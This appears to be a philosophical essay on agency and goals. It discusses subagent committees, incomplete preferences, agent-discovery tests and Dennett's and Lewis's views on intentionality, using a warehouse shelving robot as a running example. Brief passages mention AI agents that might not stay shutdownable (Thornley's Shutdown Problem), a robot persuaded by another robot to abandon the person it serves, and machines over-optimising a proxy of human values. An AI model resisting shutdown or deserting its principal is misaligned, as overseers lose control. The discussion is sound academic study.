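No single utility function over plans fits this table. If one did, the robot would swap any plan for one with higher utility. It won't swap X for Y or Y for X, so their utilities would have to be equal. The same goes for X⁺ and Y. But then X and X⁺ would also have equal utility, and the robot would have no reason to swap one for the other, as it does.

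Economists call such preferences incomplete, which is different from indifference. If the robot were indifferent between X and Y, five extra points of charge would make it give up Y.

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, describes a committee of this sort that chooses pizza toppings by unanimous vote. He points out that nobody can drain it of money by trading with it. That would require the committee to have circular preferences, but every trade it accepts leaves some member better off and none worse off. One could still write down what Wentworth calls a weak utility function, which ranks two plans correctly whenever the robot prefers one of them. Numbering the four plans 1 to 4 in the order (4, 30%), X, X⁺, Y would work, but so would putting Y second. Using a weak utility function means treating the missing preference as one the observer hasn't yet discovered, but this robot has no such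 preference, because its program refuses both swaps.

Wentworth also argues for a converse, that if preferences among a finite set of options never run in a circle, some committee's unanimous votes will produce exactly those preferences. To construct the committee, one places the options in a space with enough dimensions that one option is preferred to another exactly when it is higher along all of them, and treats each dimension as a subagent's utility. The smallest number of dimensions that works is called the order dimension, and for the plans above it is two.

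This covers agents whose preferences depend on their history. Wentworth's example is someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. If we count "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states, the preferences no longer conflict. The traveller can't swap one for the other, and so has no preference between them.

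The converse establishes which choices a committee could produce, but a machine can make those choices without containing a committee. The programmer could have written a single rule, "switch if neither number falls and at least one rises", and the robot would have made the same choices. An observer who inferred two subagents from those choices would have been describing the rule, since the robot would have had no separate parts.

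### What one utility function would require

Wentworth's committee argument leaves out uncertainty. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved a result in 2004 that covers preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. They require preferences to be transitive, so that an agent that ranks *p* at least as high as *q*, and *q* at least as high as *r*, also ranks *p* at least as high as *r*. Mixing *p* and *q* with the same third lottery, at the same odds, must not change the preference between them. And a preference that holds all along a converging series of lotteries must also hold at the limit. Preferences that meet these conditions correspond to a set *U* of utility functions, such that

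$$p \succsim q \iff E_p[u] \ge E_q[u] \;\text{ for every } u \in U$$

where *p* ≿ *q* means that the agent ranks *p* at least as high as *q*. If the preferences are also complete, one function is enough, and the formula becomes ordinary expected utility.

Suppose the robot holds the plan (6, 45%). It refuses X, which gives one box fewer, and Y, which leaves five points less charge. But it accepts a coin toss between X and Y, because the toss gives six boxes and 50 percent charge on average. This follows directly from the formula, though it might seem inconsistent to an observer who had seen the robot refuse both plans.

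The set *U* is not unique. Suppose the programmer adds a third subagent whose utility is the number of boxes plus a tenth of the charge. Whenever neither of the first two loses, the third can't lose either, so the robot makes the same choices with three subagents as with two. We therefore can't tell how many subagents the robot has, even if we know all its preferences, including those between lotteries.

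John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, with positive weights, plus a constant that doesn't affect the group's choices. He was writing about individuals and society, but the theorem applies equally to a robot and its subagents. It assumes that the subagents and the robot as a whole all maximise expected utility using the same probabilities. It also assumes that the robot respects unanimity, meaning that it is indifferent between two options whenever all the subagents are, and prefers an option that some subagent prefers and none opposes.

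The reason is fairly simple. Two lotteries with the same expected boxes and the same expected charge leave both subagents indifferent, so the robot has to be indifferent as well. Its expected utility can therefore depend on nothing but those two averages. Since mixing lotteries mixes all three expectations in the same proportions, the dependence has to be linear. If we measure utility in boxes, it takes the form

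$$U = \text{boxes} + w \times \text{charge}$$

X then has a utility of 5 + 60*w* and Y has 7 + 40*w*. They are equal when *w* is 0.1, which makes ten points of charge worth one box. The robot prefers Y if *w* is lower than that and X if it is higher. Harsanyi's theorem gives the form of the function but not the value of *w*. The theorem doesn't apply to the two-subagent robot, because that robot doesn't maximise a single utility function and so never has to settle how much charge a box is worth.

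### Would the subagents merge?

Wentworth later came to think such a committee is unstable. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that its members would gain by making a contract that turns them into a single maximiser. Their example is two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping, but the argument also applies to the robot.

Suppose the robot begins 100 shifts with X and receives one offer per shift to swap X for Y. It begins another 100 shifts with Y and receives one offer per shift to swap Y for X⁺. The committee refuses all 200 offers and ends with 100 shifts of X and 100 of Y. If the charge subagent stopped vetoing the first swap and the box subagent stopped vetoing the second, the robot would end with 100 shifts of Y and 100 of X⁺. It would still shelve 1,200 boxes, but its average charge would rise from 50 to 52.5 percent.

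The two kinds of shift may not be equally common. If only 50 shifts begin with X and 100 begin with Y, accepting every swap would reduce the total from 950 boxes to 850, and the box subagent would be right to object. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having the robot accept every swap from X to Y, but accept each swap from Y to X⁺ only with probability one half. On average it then has Y on 100 shifts, as before, and X⁺ instead of X on the other 50.

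A robot that accepts both kinds of swap ranks X⁺ above Y and Y above X. A single utility function fits this ranking. With *w* = 0.09, for example, X⁺, Y and X score 10.85, 10.6 and 10.4. The contract in effect sets an exchange rate somewhere between 0.08 and 0.1 boxes per point of charge.

*Why Not Subagents?* generalises from this. Whenever a committee prefers option B to option A but has no preference between C and either of them, a randomised contract can shift some probability from A to B without changing C's. If no such trio exists, a utility function already represents the committee's preferences. So only a utility maximiser has preferences that no contract can improve.

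The argument needs several assumptions, most of which Wentworth and Lorell list. The subagents have to look ahead when they sign the contract, although they consider only the current offer when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell admit this is odd, but say it makes sense if a designer, or a process such as evolution, sets the preferences in advance. The subagents also need the same expectations about future offers. If the box subagent expected many more swaps from Y to X⁺ than the charge subagent did, there might be no odds that both would accept, though they might make up the difference with a bet.

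The offers also have to be possible. A commenter imagined two people who could reach a better state only by passing through one where one of them is dead. No contract can help them, because no trade can reverse the death. Other commenters noted that making contracts takes resources and that bargaining can fail even between rational parties.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, made a more basic objection in the comments. He agreed that an agent can miss something better by vetoing bad-looking trades one at a time, but said that incomplete preferences don't require an agent to follow that rule. He proposed another, the Caprice Rule, under which the agent considers whole sequences of trades. It rejects any sequence if another available sequence is at least as good for every subagent and better for at least one, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest.

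Suppose the robot has X and knows that it can swap X for Y and then Y for X⁺, so it can end with X, Y or X⁺. X⁺ is as good as X for the box subagent and better for the charge subagent, so the rule excludes X. The robot makes the first swap and then either stops at Y or goes on to X⁺. It avoids the loss that the contract was meant to prevent, and still has no preference between Y and X⁺.

An agent that doesn't look ahead can't use the rule. But Thornley argued that such an agent wouldn't change its preferences either, because it wouldn't know that X⁺ had been available. He concluded that Wentworth and Lorell had shown only that a designer who looks ahead can sometimes improve such an agent by completing its preferences.

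Wentworth replied that looking ahead is not enough, because an agent seldom knows which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that the agent can use probabilities. Suppose the robot assigns a 50 percent chance to being offered X⁺ after it accepts Y, and plans to take X⁺ if offered. Accepting Y then gives it an average of six boxes and 52.5 percent charge, compared with five boxes and 60 percent charge if it keeps X. Accepting Y would help one subagent and hurt the other, so the robot may keep X without breaking the rule.

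Another commenter thought that keeping X would still be a mistake. Accepting Y would have led half the time to X⁺, which is better than X, and half the time to Y, which is not worse than X. Here a plus or minus means five points of charge more or less. Thornley showed that a rule based on this reasoning produces circular preferences. Under that rule, the robot should prefer Y to an even chance of Y⁻ or X⁺, because Y is better than Y⁻ and not worse than X⁺. It should prefer that gamble to X, because X⁺ is better than X and Y⁻ is not worse. By the same reasoning, it should prefer X to an even chance of X⁻ or Y⁺, and that gamble to Y.

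This seems to me a good answer to the claim that incomplete preferences are always irrational, but it doesn't address another of Wentworth's points. In all of Thornley's examples, the agent is indifferent to having its preferences completed and never actively wants to keep them incomplete. Thornley agreed that this was still a problem. It matters to him because *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proposes training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that they will let people shut them down. An agent that was indifferent to having its preferences completed might not keep them incomplete.

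The shelving robot's subagents are two comparisons in a program, so only the programmer can foresee an offer or sign a contract. If she expects offers like these, she can replace the subagents with a utility function in which *w* is 0.09, or she can write the Caprice Rule into the program. Either change would stop the robot from keeping X when X⁺ is sure to be available, but only the first would give it a single utility function.

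### Where one agent ends and another begins

So far we have assumed that the box subagent, the charge subagent and the robot can each have a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment to test this. It defines an agent as a system that would change how it chooses if its choices had different effects.

*Discovering Agents* gives the example of a mouse between two squares, with cheese in the right-hand one nine times in ten and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slips and goes the wrong way. It finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it tries to go right, and 0.3 if it tries to go left. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it tries to go left. By contrast, a stone may happen to be the right size to block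 a pipe, but it doesn't change if the pipe gets wider.

Suppose an engineer makes the floor by the near box slippery, so only half the trips there succeed. If the planner updates its estimate from experience, the near box now scores 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. The far pallet still scores 6, so the planner adapts by sending the robot there. The test also requires that it adapt because of what its choice brings about. If someone rewired the robot so that every choice led to the same trip, the scores would always be equal. To pass, the planner must then stop responding to the slippery floor, which it does if it always breaks ties the same way.

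The wheel controller fails this test because its rule stays the same even when the rule has the opposite effect. If the engineer reverses the motor's wiring, the controller measures a speed of zero, increases the power and drives the robot backwards. The error grows, so the controller increases the power further. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. But they add that the thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

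A planner would also fail if its programmer had typed in the 90 percent chance of success, because the slippery floor wouldn't change its scores. A robot with a hard-coded utility function can therefore pass this test, but not if its world model is entirely hard-coded too, unless we count the programmer as part of the agent.

The experiment can also distinguish goals from means. The planner slows the robot down when it carries glasses. If an engineer changed things so that speed no longer affected breakages or the length of the trip, the planner would have no reason to respond to anything that changes the robot's speed, so speed was only a means. Getting boxes onto the shelf is a goal, because the planner would still respond to changes in what puts them there even if nothing further depended on the boxes.

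Kenton and colleagues count agents by grouping decisions that serve the same utility. They apply this method to a common design for learning systems, in which a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor picks an action. They treat the actor as trying to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic as trying to predict accurately. These are different utilities, so they count two agents. If they model only the action, its effects and the reward, leaving out the critic's predictions, they count one agent that seeks reward. They consider both descriptions accurate, with the first being more detailed.

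The method can mistake two agents for one when they have the same goal. In one example from Kenton and colleagues, a person and a robot work together to satisfy the person's preferences, and the method assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect and hope to fix it. The example shows that sharing a goal isn't enough to make two systems one agent. Two shelving robots in the same warehouse would still be two agents, even if each had a utility function that counted every box on every shelf.

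The two-subagent robot counts as two agents if our model includes each subagent's vote, because the votes serve different utilities. If the model includes only the final decision to switch plans, the robot counts as one agent that cares about boxes and charge. The method assumes that such an agent maximises the sum of its utilities, but that assumption fails here because the robot refuses swaps that would raise the sum.

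MacDermott and colleagues later criticised the test, which MacDermott had helped develop. The algorithm needs a model that marks some variables as mechanisms, such as the rule by which the mouse chooses. It can find an agent in one model and none in another that is essentially the same but represents those variables differently. It also gives only a yes-or-no answer about whether something is an agent, whereas their measure of goal-directedness allows for degrees.

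*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) starts from four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues more generally that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame.

An agent's boundary can shift with what it is doing. In an example borrowed from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick may count as part of the person using it or as part of their surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Kenton and colleagues had already acknowledged that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables are in the causal model. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of doing so, and we need some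 further principle to dismiss that description. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. The shelving robot seems to adapt, because it goes to different places as its sensor readings change. But its rule, to take the highest score, never changes, so one could equally call it fixed.

Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical and say they have not rigorously defined reference frames or proved their claim. Their examples make a good case that someone has to choose a frame before asking whether a system is an agent. The examples don't show that any choice is as good as any other, though Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice arbitrary. For instance, only one of the two descriptions of the battery loop still gave the right prediction after an engineer removed the loop. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest predictive power as a possible way to choose between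 frames.

Wentworth's reply to Steiner is also consistent with frame-dependence. In Abel and colleagues' terms, his phrase "the utility function I hard-coded" already specifies a frame.

### Coalitions in which every member gains

Some researchers treat every agent as a coalition of smaller ones. Richard Ngo, who writes about AI alignment, has argued for a "scale-free" theory of agency that would apply at many levels of abstraction. He thinks such a theory has to describe conflict within an agent, because the main obstacle to achieving one goal is often the agent's other goals. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) work out one version of the idea mathematically in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*.

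They represent an agent as a probability distribution *P*<sub>i</sub> over outcomes. The more probable an outcome is under the distribution, the more the agent favours it, and its utility for outcome *o* is log *P*<sub>i</sub>(*o*). They chose this utility because programmers usually train neural networks to give high log-probability to the right answers. Several agents combine by "logarithmic pooling":

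$$P(o) = \frac{1}{Z} \prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

The weights *β*<sub>i</sub> are positive and add up to one, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. This amounts to taking a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and converting the result back into probabilities. An agent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own:

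$$E_P[\log P_i] > E_{P_i}[\log P_i]$$

The main theorems show that subagents cannot all gain at once when there are only two possible outcomes. For example, if one subagent gives the near box a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.6, equal weights produce a pooled probability of about 0.71. Both subagents favour the near box, so the second gains and the first loses. With three or more outcomes, every subagent can gain in some cases, but never if they simply average their probabilities (linear pooling).

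To see how this works, suppose that both subagents strongly favour the near box but disagree about the alternatives:

| | Box subagent | Charge subagent | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near box | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.918 | 0.90 |
| far pallet | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| charging dock | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.041 | 0.05 |
| change in utility for each subagent | | | +0.016 | −0.042 |

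Logarithmic pooling multiplies probabilities, so an outcome that either subagent considers very unlikely loses much of its probability. The two disputed outcomes together fall from 10 percent to about 8, and the near box gains the difference. For each subagent, this gain slightly outweighs the loss from shifting probability from its second choice to its third. Linear pooling leaves the near box at 90 percent, so neither subagent has a gain to offset that loss. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to choosing one member at random and letting it decide the outcome.

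Not every group can benefit. Lee and colleagues also construct groups for which no choice of positive weights leaves every member better off.

I have doubts about applying this to the robot. The gain in the example comes from giving more probability to the near box, which either subagent could have done alone. If the box subagent made the near box certain, its expected utility would rise by 0.27, compared with 0.016 from joining the coalition. The theorems compare what each member gets from the coalition with what it gets from its own distribution, not with the best it could get alone.

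The framework also uses one number, a probability, for both belief and preference, so an agent favours whatever it considers probable. That may suit a language model, whose outputs are probabilities of words. But using one number for both erases the shelving robot's distinction between its utility function and its world model, which made the hard-coded case look clear.

A theory that applies at every level also needs to include an account of how the levels are related. Lee and colleagues consider an agent made up of desires to eat, sleep and play, and conclude that the agent as a whole can gain from joining a group without every desire gaining. For example, a person could benefit from a job that leaves no time to play. Showing that a coalition benefits its members therefore doesn't show that it benefits the members' own parts, so someone who wants to call the whole a single contented agent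 has to check each level separately.

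## Do people have goals in a deeper sense than the robot does?

Comparing the robot with people requires an account of what people's goals are like, and the four possible answers to the puzzle differ mainly in that account.

### What people might have that the robot lacks

Philosophers call the property of being about something "intentionality". A wish for rain and a weather map both have it. The map is about the weather only because people draw and read it that way, so philosophers call its intentionality derived. John Searle holds that people's thoughts have original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone else's purposes. If he is right, the shelving robot is like the map, in that its variable is about boxes because a programmer meant it to be.

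One argument for this view is that meaning can't be derived from something else forever. The map gets its meaning from the intentions of the person who drew it. If those intentions got their meaning from something else, we could ask where that thing got its meaning, and a mind seems like the natural place to stop. A second argument is that people know their own meanings and goals directly. Kripke, in the book that introduced "quus", finds it bizarre to suppose that he has only indirect access to what he means by "plus". Similarly, people don't need to study their own brains to know that they want lunch.

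Fred Dretske proposed that learning makes the difference. Dennett (1988) explains in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* that Dretske wanted to know how an internal state can be wrong about something. A doorbell that rings because of a short circuit is wrong only because people installed it to announce visitors. Dretske thought that repeated experience can give an animal's states the function of indicating something, without anyone assigning it. He told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality in this way but could not have it when it was first made.

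By this standard, a robot that revises its estimate of how often a trip succeeds could come to have beliefs of its own. But the ten points it assigns to each box never change, so that value would remain the programmer's. If a second robot had learned through rewards to value each box at ten points, it could have a goal of its own, even though its program was now identical to the first robot's.

Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period in which a state acquires its meaning and the later period in which it can be mistaken. The theory also excludes anything innate, such as whatever makes a newly hatched cuckoo roll the other eggs out of the nest, and Dretske accepted that there are no innate beliefs. Dennett replied that if trial and error within a lifetime can give a state its function, trial and error over many generations can too.

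Other philosophers base goals on being alive rather than on learning. A bacterium uses food to rebuild the membrane and enzymes that let it take in food, and it falls apart if it stops. On the definition that Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed in 2009, an agent regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and thereby helps to keep itself in existence. Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich argued in 2017 that organisms have purposes of their own because the effects of their activity help to produce the conditions for their existence. The bacterium itself benefits from swimming towards sugar, whatever anyone thinks of it, whereas the robot shelves boxes for the warehouse's benefit.

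The robot's battery loop doesn't complete such a circle. When the battery goes flat, the robot stops working, but its wheels and chip stay intact and someone can recharge it later. A robot that could replace its worn wheels with spares would come a little closer, although people would still have to make the spares. Now suppose a robot makes all its parts from scrap, including the furnace and arm it makes them with, and every part wears out within a month. This robot will exist next year only if it keeps replacing its parts. Barandiaran and colleagues did not restrict their definition to living organisms, so they would have little reason to exclude it.

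But on this account, this robot's purpose would be to keep itself going. The ten points per box would serve that purpose only if shelving boxes helped it get scrap. If its utility function made it fetch boxes while its furnace wore out, the robot would be acting against its own purpose by pursuing exactly what its programmer specified.

Self-maintenance also accounts well for human hunger and fear, but not for a hunger striker's goal or a wish for strangers to be happy. A defender can say that these goals still arise from a body that maintains itself. That may explain why people have goals at all, but it doesn't explain which goals they have. Self-maintenance is therefore a real difference between the bacterium and the shelving robot, but a poor guide to what a person or a robot is trying to achieve.

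### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett denies that anything has original intentionality of the kind Searle describes. His main example is the "two-bitser", the coin tester in an American soft-drink machine. When someone inserts a US quarter, the tester goes into a state, Q, that we might translate as "this is a quarter". Sometimes it rejects a genuine quarter, and certain metal slugs also put it into state Q. Nothing in the device makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs. Accepting a slug counts as a mistake only because the people who design, own and use the machine want it to detect quarters.

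Now someone ships the machine to Panama. Vending machines can't distinguish US quarters from the quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The tester accepts quarter-balboas and goes into the same physical state as it did for US quarters. But its new owners want quarter-balboas, so US quarters are now the slugs. The state that meant "this is a US quarter" now means "this is a quarter-balboa", although nothing inside the machine has changed.

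Dennett asks what the machine's internal state means when it accepts its first balboa. If the holder of the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chose the machine because it can detect balboas, Dennett would say that it identifies the first one correctly. If the machine arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing until someone sees a use for it. It makes no difference if the machine's counter still shows 1,435,792 from its time in the United States. A second machine, made to order for Panama, could be physically identical and differ only in its history.

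The philosophers Dennett is arguing against can accept all this, because they regard talk about what an artefact perceives as metaphor. They disagree with him when he applies the same rules to people. Suppose someone takes a man named Jones to a planet that has "schmorses" instead of horses, and only a trained biologist could tell the two apart. Jones sees a schmorse. Dennett's opponents say that Jones either wrongly believes he is seeing a horse or rightly believes he is seeing a schmorse, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about which of these Jones believes.

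To argue for this, he describes a much more sophisticated robot. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you build a robot to carry the capsule in which you will sleep until 2401. Since you can't give instructions while asleep, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make alliances with other robots on the same mission. It sets its own subsidiary goals, some of which may take a century. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon you.

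Someone who thinks no artefact can have original intentionality must say this robot only seems to make plans, because it exists to preserve the sleeper. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes living things as survival machines that exist to preserve their genes. By the same reasoning, people's intentionality would derive from that of their genes. Dennett knows this sounds odd, since genes can't want or represent anything. He therefore ends the regress at natural selection, which favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic sound, even though it had no foresight and represented no reasons. On this view, our intentionality derives from natural selection, as the vending machine's derives from its designers and the franchise holder.

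Selection also left no text to consult about what anything is for. The panda's "thumb" is an enlarged wrist bone that now does a thumb's job, and Dennett thinks it is no more really a wrist bone than it is a thumb. He draws the same conclusion about thoughts. In his example, based on Putnam's work, a tribe uses the word "glug" for an invisible explosive gas in its marshes. All the glug they have met is methane. If we show them acetylene and they call it glug, nothing in their past behaviour, their dispositions or the laws of nature determines whether they have made a mistake. If they were hoping for more glug, nothing determines whether acetylene is what they were hoping for, either. People therefore face the same difficulty as the shelving robot does with packs of six.

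The argument about the sleeper's robot has a gap. It shows that we can't dismiss a system's goals merely because something else's interests explain why the system exists, or we would have to dismiss our own. Searle's side could accept that and still say that people have some further feature, such as consciousness, that the shelving robot lacks. They could also object that "derived" has changed its meaning, because the franchise holder intended the machine to detect balboas, whereas natural selection never intended anything. The glug example therefore seems better evidence for Dennett's conclusion. It shows directly that the meaning of a person's thought can be unsettled, without comparing selection to a designer.

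A new use can also change less about a coin tester than about the shelving robot, because the tester only sorts coins and doesn't rank outcomes. Suppose a film studio buys the robot to stack empty cartons as scenery. Stacking a full carton, which used to be a success, is now a mistake. The move changes what the robot's goal is about, at least on Dennett's view, but the robot still ranks trips exactly as before.

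### Patterns without a deeper fact

Dennett argues that even if there is no deeper fact about what a system wants, an observer can still be right or wrong about whether a pattern exists. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

He illustrates the test with six frames of 900 dots, each black or white. The same program printed five black bars in every frame and then added different amounts of random noise. A full list of the dots takes 900 bits. A shorter description might be "five bars, except for the following dots". If a fraction *q* of the dots are exceptions, then listing which of *N* dots they are takes on average at least

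$$N\left(q \log_2 \frac{1}{q} + (1-q) \log_2 \frac{1}{1-q}\right)$$

bits. With a quarter of the 900 dots wrong, this comes to about 730, so the bars are still a real pattern even after we add the few bits it takes to describe them. With half the dots wrong it comes to 900, and the description saves nothing. In the last of Dennett's frames the noise has destroyed the pattern in this way.

We can apply the same test to goals. Suppose we record 1,000 choices between two options, so that a full list takes 1,000 bits, and suppose it takes 100 bits to state a goal that predicts the choices. The robot departs from its goal in 3 percent of cases because of faults. A person departs from hers in 20 percent:

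| | Choices predicted | Bits for the exceptions | Total with the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 97% | 194 | 294 |
| Person | 80% | 722 | 822 |
| Coin tosses | 50% | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The robot's goal and the person's goal both pass this test, while a goal invented for the coin fails it. The robot's pattern is cleaner, but the person's is also real by this test.

A critic like Steiner might say that once we know all the physical facts, we no longer need the goal. Dennett answers with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of square cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. This rule is the entire physics of the grid, and anyone can use it to predict the grid's future without error. Yet some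 arrangements of cells behave like moving objects, which could be used to build a computer. By one estimate, a self-reproducing machine containing a general-purpose computer would take about 10 trillion cells.

If such a computer played chess against itself, an observer could predict its next move by working out a good move for White, instead of applying the rule to trillions of cells for hundreds of thousands of steps. The prediction will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray cells may break the machine, but it takes far less computation. The physicist's perfect knowledge doesn't make the pattern disappear, so this is a good reply to the claim that complete physical knowledge turns goals into fictions.

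Dennett also argues that patterns of this kind have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Whether passers-by understand the sign predicts the size of the crowd better than the colour of the letters does, and he thinks that finding such a predictive pattern means finding a cause.

But real patterns can conflict. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, whose accounts of what a woman named Ella believes and wants mostly agree. However, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can treat this as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown does when he is wrong about whether Ella will order steak or lobster. Over many predictions the two may do equally well, with no pattern in their errors that either could use to improve. Dennett says that nothing deeper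 would then make one of them right about what Ella really believed.

The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the conflict, because Brown and Jones predict different things. Davidson's case is like swapping the robot's labels 0 and 1, while Ella's is more like the two descriptions of the battery loop before anyone has removed the loop. An engineer could settle that dispute by disconnecting a part. Brown and Jones could also study Ella's brain and might be able to predict her decision, but Dennett says they would then be relying on physical details rather than on her beliefs and desires.

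Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test, meant to be more realist, based on how hard it is to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. In a good case, a short program can do the interpreting. For the shelving robot, the program would specify which memory addresses hold the scores and which voltages stand for 1. Putnam's rock would need a list that assigns a meaning to each minute separately. Nobody yet knows how long the program would have to be for a person's desires.

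Dennett calls his position "mild realism", but leaves readers to decide whether the label helps. His position lies between two of the four answers because he agrees that neither the robot nor the person has goals in a deeper sense, but also thinks we can be objectively right to attribute goals to both.

### Values that someone wrote down

The case for the robot is that its programmer typed ten points per box into its code and can still read that line. Steiner developed the human half of the contrast in a later series of posts, *Reducing Goodhart*. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. For example, if a test of 100 questions is a good guide to how much students know, a school that tries to raise scores may end up teaching only those 100 answers. People who worry about AI often describe this using a person's true values, *V*, and a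 machine's approximation of them, *U*, which diverge when the machine pursues *U* hard enough.

Steiner objects that people have no *V* and that their values are not written in their brains as code that someone could read. An observer who wants to infer a person's values has to decide which atoms belong to the person, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and how to extend the result to new situations. Different decisions can give very different values, and Steiner thinks no single way of deciding is privileged. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he says that even someone who knew the exact state of his brain might be able to infer different things about what he wants. He thinks these inferences can all be acceptable models of the same physical system, rather than competing guesses about one truth.

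If people have no true values, the danger from a machine that learns values is that it could model people in ways they object to, not that it could miss their true values. It could also push the world into a strange state in which the acceptable models of people all conflict. Steiner thinks the whole notion of human preferences would break down in such a state, so he doesn't think it might be a paradise by the right standard.

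A commenter objected that these points show only that a good description of someone's values is hard to find, not that none exists. Steiner replied that he was mostly arguing against the assumption that people have a utility function by which we can judge the machine. The difficulties he lists support this narrower claim better than they support the claim that no description of a person is best.

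Steiner argues that people lack values written in Fortran, but this doesn't commit him to saying that a machine with such values has goals in a deeper sense. An observer of the robot faces some of the same decisions as an observer of a person, such as whether the charging dock is part of the robot.

Anyone who claims that the robot's goals are deeper has to explain why writing a goal down would make it deeper. A warehouse manager could write "ten points per box, minus one per minute" on a card and follow it in every decision at work. Her goal would then be as explicit as the robot's, but few would say that the card had given her a deeper desire. If asked what she really wanted, she would probably say to keep her job. Dennett similarly says that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic intentionality than one on paper.

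Unlike the card, which the manager can throw away, the utility function produces the robot's choices, and an engineer can change them all by changing the ten to thirty. Nobody knows of a number like that in a brain. So the robot's goal is easier to find than a person's, and inspecting the robot rules out more rival descriptions of its goal. The goal is more precise, but that doesn't show that the robot has a kind of wanting that people lack.

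### Solving for Karl's desires

Wentworth's remark about atoms applies equally to people and the robot, and he thinks we can speak precisely about the goals of both if we choose the right level of description. This requires some way of getting from the physical facts to a person's desires. The philosopher David Lewis (1974) stated the problem in *Radical interpretation* by imagining a man named Karl, about whom we know only the physical facts.

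Lewis supposes that we know all the physical facts about Karl, including the masses and charges of his particles, the fields and radiation around him, his physical history, and what would have happened if things had been different. From these facts we have to work out what Karl believes and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean.

Lewis proposed several principles for doing so. One is that Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does. If his arm goes up at an auction, we should credit him with beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea. He may want the painting, or he may want to greet a friend at the back of the room. The physical facts help us choose between these explanations, because they include whether his arm would have gone up if the friend had stayed at home. Another is a principle of charity, by which we should take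 Karl to believe and desire what we would in his place, assuming he shares our basic values and ways of learning from experience.

The principle of charity lets us reject the account on which Karl wants the opposite of everything he pursues and is hopeless at getting it, because we would not want those things in his place. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem shows that simplicity cannot rule that account out. One could object that the interpreter supplies the principle of charity, and that it isn't among the physical facts. A defender of Lewis can reply that the principle is part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire", so someone who ignored it would be talking about something else, as a chemist would be if she used "acid" for anything blue.

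But charity is hard to apply to the robot. An interpreter who asks what she would want after hours of carrying boxes will wrongly credit the robot with a wish to sit down. She has to rely instead on how well a goal explains the robot's choices and on what she can find in its program. So even if people and the robot both have goals, we may need different principles to find them.

In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis called his earlier statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", since there are others of Karl's kind. Considering others of the same kind also helps with machines that break. If one robot's comparison circuit has worn out and the circuits in 999 others of the same model find the larger score, we have a reason to call the odd one faulty. The comparison doesn't help if the programmer typed a plus sign where she meant a minus, because all 1,000 robots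 will then give longer trips higher scores.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* attributes to W. V. Quine the view that there is never one correct way to determine what someone means and believes. If he was right, even a perfect version of Lewis's method would leave several accounts of what Karl means and believes.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, takes up the same project for machines. He starts from a system's algorithm, its current state and the relevant facts about its environment, rather than from the physical facts. He aims to produce a log of the system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes. The shelving robot's log might include the goal of having boxes on the shelf, a credence of 0.9 that the trip to the near box will put one there, and the decision to make that trip.

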